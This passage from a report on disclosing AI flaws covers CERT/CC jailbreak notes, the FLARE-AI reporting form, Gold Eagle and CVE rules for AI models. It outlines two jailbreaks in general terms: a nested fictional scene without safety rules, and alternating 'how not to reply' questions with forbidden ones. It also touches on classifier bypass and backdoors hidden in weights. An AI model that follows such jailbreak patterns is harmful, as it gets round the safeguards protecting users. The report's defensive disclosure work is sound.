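The tester tells the provider and the host about the flaw on the same day, because otherwise the provider might post a corrected template on its public page while the host still runs the old one. The host contacts the deployers because only the host has a list of them. If the tester knows that one deployer's product is already leaking data, the tester should tell that deployer on day 0, before anyone else.

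The deployers learn of the flaw in two groups to limit leaks. If each recipient had an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 18% with ten recipients (the provider, the host and eight deployers) and 57% with all 42. The eight learn of it early because their products could do the most damage. The filter they receive contains clues about the attack, so the host should send it to a named security contact at each company rather than to a general mailing list.

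People who run private copies of the model hear nothing until day 45. Neither the provider nor the host can reach them, so the public notice has to include the corrected file. A shorter schedule would protect them sooner but leave the host less time. By day 20, the provider should also bring in any other hosts it knows of, even though this makes a leak more likely.

The parties should agree at the start on what would end the secrecy early, such as a leak or signs of an attack. If that happens, all forty deployers should get the filter the same day, even if the fix isn't finished. The provider would normally write the public notice because its file contains the fault. The host can add the date of its own update, and each deployer can tell its users whether anyone exploited its product. If the provider refuses to publish, the host, the tester or a coordinator can write the notice instead.

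### CERT/CC's notes on jailbreaks

CERT/CC has coordinated reports of jailbreaks as well as ordinary software flaws. In January 2025 it published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions*, a note on a jailbreak that used questions about a particular period in history. OpenAI was the only vendor involved, and Cullen, who wrote the note, quotes its reply thanking the finder and promising to keep working on safety.

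Three months later, CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) described a case with many vendors. In one jailbreak, the user asks the model to imagine a fictional scene, then a second scene inside it where the safety rules no longer apply. The note lists eight affected services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. In the other, which affected seven of the eight, the user asks how the model should not reply to a request, then alternates between forbidden and ordinary questions. Almost the same wording worked on all the services, and CERT/CC took this as evidence of a weakness common to many models. It rated each jailbreak alone as low severity but thought the number of affected services raised the risk.

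CERT/CC gave vendors different amounts of time before publishing its note on 25 April. It notified OpenAI and four others on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, so OpenAI had 50 days and X had 17. The note lists Copilot as affected but does not list Microsoft among the notified vendors.

The note also doesn't reliably show which vendors fixed their services. According to the note, various vendors sent statements and changed their services, but the only statement it includes is from DeepSeek. DeepSeek called the finding a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural vulnerability, and said the model had hallucinated the system prompt that the finder thought it had leaked. CERT/CC recorded DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first jailbreak, although the note's text lists DeepSeek among the affected services. The status of the other six vendors is "unknown". Some may have replied privately,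 and the note may be out of date. In a case like this, the finder should keep a separate list of vendors and retest each service after publication.

CERT/CC's Vultron protocol, which Allen Householder published in 2022, is more formal. Longpre and colleagues describe it as a model of multi-party disclosure built on defined states. In outline, it tracks three things separately. The first is each party's handling of the report, from receiving it through judging it valid to accepting, deferring or closing it. The second is the embargo, an agreed period of secrecy that someone has to propose and the parties can revise or end. The third is the state of the flaw itself, including whether the vendor knows of it, whether a fix exists, whether users have the fix, and whether the public or attackers know. On day 20 of the invented example, the provider has a fix, the host has accepted the report but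 not yet installed the fix, and the embargo is active. Tracking these separately keeps the host from assuming it is safe just because a fix exists.

The states suit AI flaws less well than ordinary software flaws. Longpre and colleagues note that a model isn't always clearly exploited or unexploited. If a provider's update lowers a jailbreak's success rate from 90% to 4%, the parties may disagree about whether the flaw is fixed. They should agree in advance on the highest success rate that will count as fixed and the number of tries used to measure it.

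### FLARE-AI

Researchers had repeatedly asked Longpre and colleagues where to report a flaw that affected several AI developers, and the answer was often to use several systems, each with its own form. The group's FLARE-AI project began with a survey of 12 such systems. Four belong to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The others include those of CERT/CC, CISA (the US cybersecurity agency) and MITRE (the non-profit secretariat of the CVE Program), as well as several public databases of AI incidents and flaws.

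| What Longpre and colleagues compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Total fields in the form | 7 in OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd, 53 in MITRE's |
| Required fields | 4 in OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd, up to 20 in CISA's |
| Process for sharing reports with other organisations | 8 of 12 |
| Route to making a report public | 9 of 12 |
| Anonymous reports | 3 of 12 |
| Guidance on sexual images of children | 1 of 12 |

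The count of eight systems that coordinate with others overstates how much coordination happens, because the survey recorded whether a system had a process for sharing, not how often anyone used it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models probably have the same flaw. Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms asked whether the reporter had published the flaw or was about to, which every party to an embargo needs to know.

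Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues asked 49 experts at 32 organisations what a form for reporting AI flaws should collect, since most existing forms omitted basics such as the model's version. Fourteen were academics and nine worked for AI developers, but only four came from coordination bodies. Some security researchers tried the early form on real flaws they had found before. People who file reports wanted short forms, while recipients wanted detail. Developers also asked for the reporter's country, because their legal duties differ by place. Coordination bodies asked for a field listing whom the reporter has already told.

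FLARE-AI's form has six required fields and up to 30 in all. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If the answer to the last question is yes, the form stops the report and directs the person to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine which of four types the report falls under, such as a vulnerability or a real-world incident, and the form shows only the fields relevant to that type.

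When the reporter names a model, FLARE-AI suggests recipients from a list of dozens of developers, agencies, coordinators and databases. It also bases its suggestions on the type of flaw, such as CERT/CC for a security vulnerability or an incident database for a harm that has already happened. The reporter chooses who receives the report, or can download it and send it by hand. Reports are machine-readable, and FLARE-AI can convert them into the formats that CERT/CC and other bodies use. FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports, so attackers have no single collection of unfixed flaws to steal.

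This design would solve only part of the invented case. Naming the model would bring in its provider, and the tester could add the host, but the report would not identify the forty deployers. Longpre and colleagues leave this kind of problem to future work. They class it as a supply-chain vulnerability, in which a flaw spreads through fine-tuning, dependence on another company's API or shared training data. Their sample report, about recovering part of an OpenAI model's weights through its API, lists OpenAI and a general flaw database as planned recipients, but no host or deployer.

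Sending a report to dozens of recipients at once also makes a leak more likely. The planned connections would reduce this risk by giving developers the full technical details and incident databases only the public information. FLARE-AI doesn't set the publication date, so the reporter or a coordinator still has to negotiate it.

Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. The people they consulted came mostly from North America and Europe. The system was still a demonstration when it launched on 1 July 2026. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) explain in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that it delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For everyone else, it produced the report and a list of recipients, and the reporter had to send it.

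### The coordination centre proposed in 2025

A year before FLARE-AI, Longpre and Appel were among 34 people who proposed an AI Disclosure Coordination Center. It would receive each report and pass it to the affected parties across the supply chain, including data providers, hosting services, app developers and government agencies. The public would hear after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the delay and handle requests to extend it.

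FLARE-AI does the delivery part of this plan without the organisation. The reporter keeps control and doesn't have to trust anyone with a store of secrets, but has to do the work the centre's staff would have done. In the invented case, the centre could have told the host on day 40 whether it could have two more weeks, and asked it to confirm that all forty deployers had received their notices. With FLARE-AI, the tester would have to settle both by email.

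The centre would need money, staff and the trust of companies that compete with one another. It would also hold a collection of unrepaired flaws, which FLARE-AI avoids doing. The two would work well together, with reports submitted through FLARE-AI's form and the centre responsible for what happens next. But in August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still calling for something much like the centre, an independent body to take jailbreak reports.

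### The Frontier Model Forum and Gold Eagle

The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement covers what developers tell one another, which FLARE-AI found the hardest part of the problem to observe. It lets members exchange warnings about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement would suit the CERT/CC jailbreaks, where the same wording worked on several members' models. It would help the forty deployers less, because they would hear a warning only if a member passed it on. A finder also can't tell from outside how often members use it.

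The US government's clearinghouse deals mainly with ordinary software. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the order tells the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA to set up the clearinghouse to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches, together with AI and infrastructure companies. The White House announced it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) quotes an official who said that AI models now find vulnerabilities on an unprecedented scale, and that the clearinghouse should stop organisations from wasting effort on the same ones.

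Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but can't order a company to make one, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). At launch the government had not explained who would run it from day to day, how it would protect sensitive data, or how it would fit with CISA's existing work. By mid-August CISA had explained how it would fit. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* describes a tool that checks incoming reports, removes duplicates and opens a case for each report that qualifies. The cases go into VINCE, the platform CISA uses for coordinated disclosure.

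The White House promised that its clearinghouse for software patches would use AI to keep ahead of adversaries (ABA Banking Journal, *White House announces cybersecurity clearinghouse for software patches*, 2026). Experts thought such promises were overblown but expected some help in deciding which patches to install first (Geller, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026). In October, Geller reported that CISA was missing from a separate federal effort (*White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, 2026), so it isn't clear which agency will lead on AI security.

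For a finder, Gold Eagle is mostly another way to get a report into VINCE. It could accept the chat template case, which is a software vulnerability with a patch, but it would probably reject a jailbreak or a chatbot that promises refunds. Before sending a flaw that is still secret, a finder should ask who will see the report.

### How many CVE records, and who issues them

The current rules for CVE records took effect on 25 August 2026. Only organisations that the CVE Program has authorised may issue CVE numbers, each within an approved scope. Many are software makers that cover their own products, and others are coordinators, bug bounty companies or national response teams.

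The issuer whose scope fits best, often the product's maker, gets the first chance to assign a number. If the vulnerability is already public and that issuer declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root decides whether the vulnerability is real. If it is, the Root has another issuer assign the number within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. Before publication, no such deadline applies, and if the maker denies that a vulnerability exists, the finder has to use a dispute procedure. This may tempt a finder who wants a number to publish early, but giving downstream parties time to protect themselves matters more.

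An issuer now loses its first chance to assign a number if finders cannot request one without accepting terms that would restrict the record's publication, as the non-disclosure terms of some bounty programmes might. The finder can then ask another issuer, though the rule presumably doesn't release anyone from an agreement already signed.

To decide how many numbers a case needs, the issuer asks which problems can be fixed independently of one another.

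| Situation | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Several products contain the same vulnerable code | One, shared by all of them |
| Several products have a similar flaw in separate code, or the issuer can't tell | Usually one for each |
| Several products make unsafe use of a feature or specification that has a safe use | One for each vulnerable product |
| The feature or specification has no safe use | One |
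| A product installs a new version of a component to remove the component's flaw | None for the product; its notice cites the component's number |

The chat template flaw would get one number, and its record would list the provider's model package and the affected versions of the file. The forty deployers would cite that number instead of getting their own. If one of them had also let its chat read every customer's orders, that would be a separate flaw with its own number. The records about MCP's STDIO can't settle that dispute because, under the same rules, issuers should assign one number per product even when they are unsure whether a safe use exists.

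The rules also require a host that is an issuer to tell the provider if it learns of the flaw in the template. If the provider is an issuer too, the host must let it assign the number. If several issuers with a claim can't agree, the lowest supervising body they have in common decides.

### Records for hosted models, jailbreaks and weights

A flaw in a hosted model can have a CVE record, since an issuer may not refuse a CVE number only because the product uses AI or runs in the cloud. If all the affected products exist only as hosted services, the record must carry a tag saying so, as EchoLeak's does. The record must not carry the tag if people can also download the model.

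Jailbreaks seldom qualify for a CVE record, because most do not breach a computer system. The CVE rules also advise against treating a bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability, and a safety classifier seems to be such a technique. They make exceptions if the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific fault. Wording that fools a classifier would therefore probably not count, but a bug that kept part of every message from reaching the classifier might. CERT/CC gave the two jailbreaks of April 2025 its own numbers, so a flaw can have a public identifier without a CVE record.

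The rules don't exclude weights, but some people in the field want them excluded. NVIDIA argues that a record for an individual model usually has the wrong scope, because the weights are a file of numbers and the real vulnerabilities are in the software that loads and uses them. NVIDIA supplies AI models and software, so it has an interest in the answer, but the CVE Program's own AI working group has taken a similar view. According to the *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, the group has drafted a guide to when AI flaws should get CVE numbers, which emphasises that most problems arise in applications.

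NVIDIA's argument is strong for prompt injection, where a deployer can limit the damage whichever model it uses. It is weaker when someone has hidden a backdoor, a trained response to a secret trigger, in the model's weights. Repairing the surrounding software would not remove the backdoor, so the weights file would have to be replaced. The rules allow issuers to treat a product altered to be malicious as a vulnerability. A downloadable weights file also has a name and a revision, so a record can identify it.

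In practice, vulnerability records for prompt injection name the application. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists 19 records in this category of weakness. The latest, from October 2026, gives the affected versions of GitLab, a platform for software projects. Longpre and colleagues mention only two CVE records related to machine learning, a count that is now far too low. The list of 19 also undercounts prompt injection records, because EchoLeak's record uses a broader category.

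A record helps a deployer only if the deployer can tell that its product contains the affected part. At an online forum on AI and vulnerability reports held by the CVE Program (2026) in July 2026, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat, a software company, said that inconsistent names and missing identifiers make it hard to connect a flaw in a component with the products that use it. Daniel Larson of CISA said that AI tools increasingly find flaws in components and abandoned projects where it is unclear who should assign a CVE number. A business that rents a model may know the model's name but not which template file the host has installed. The host should therefore include the model's version and the file's revision, along with the CVE number, in its notice to the forty deployers.
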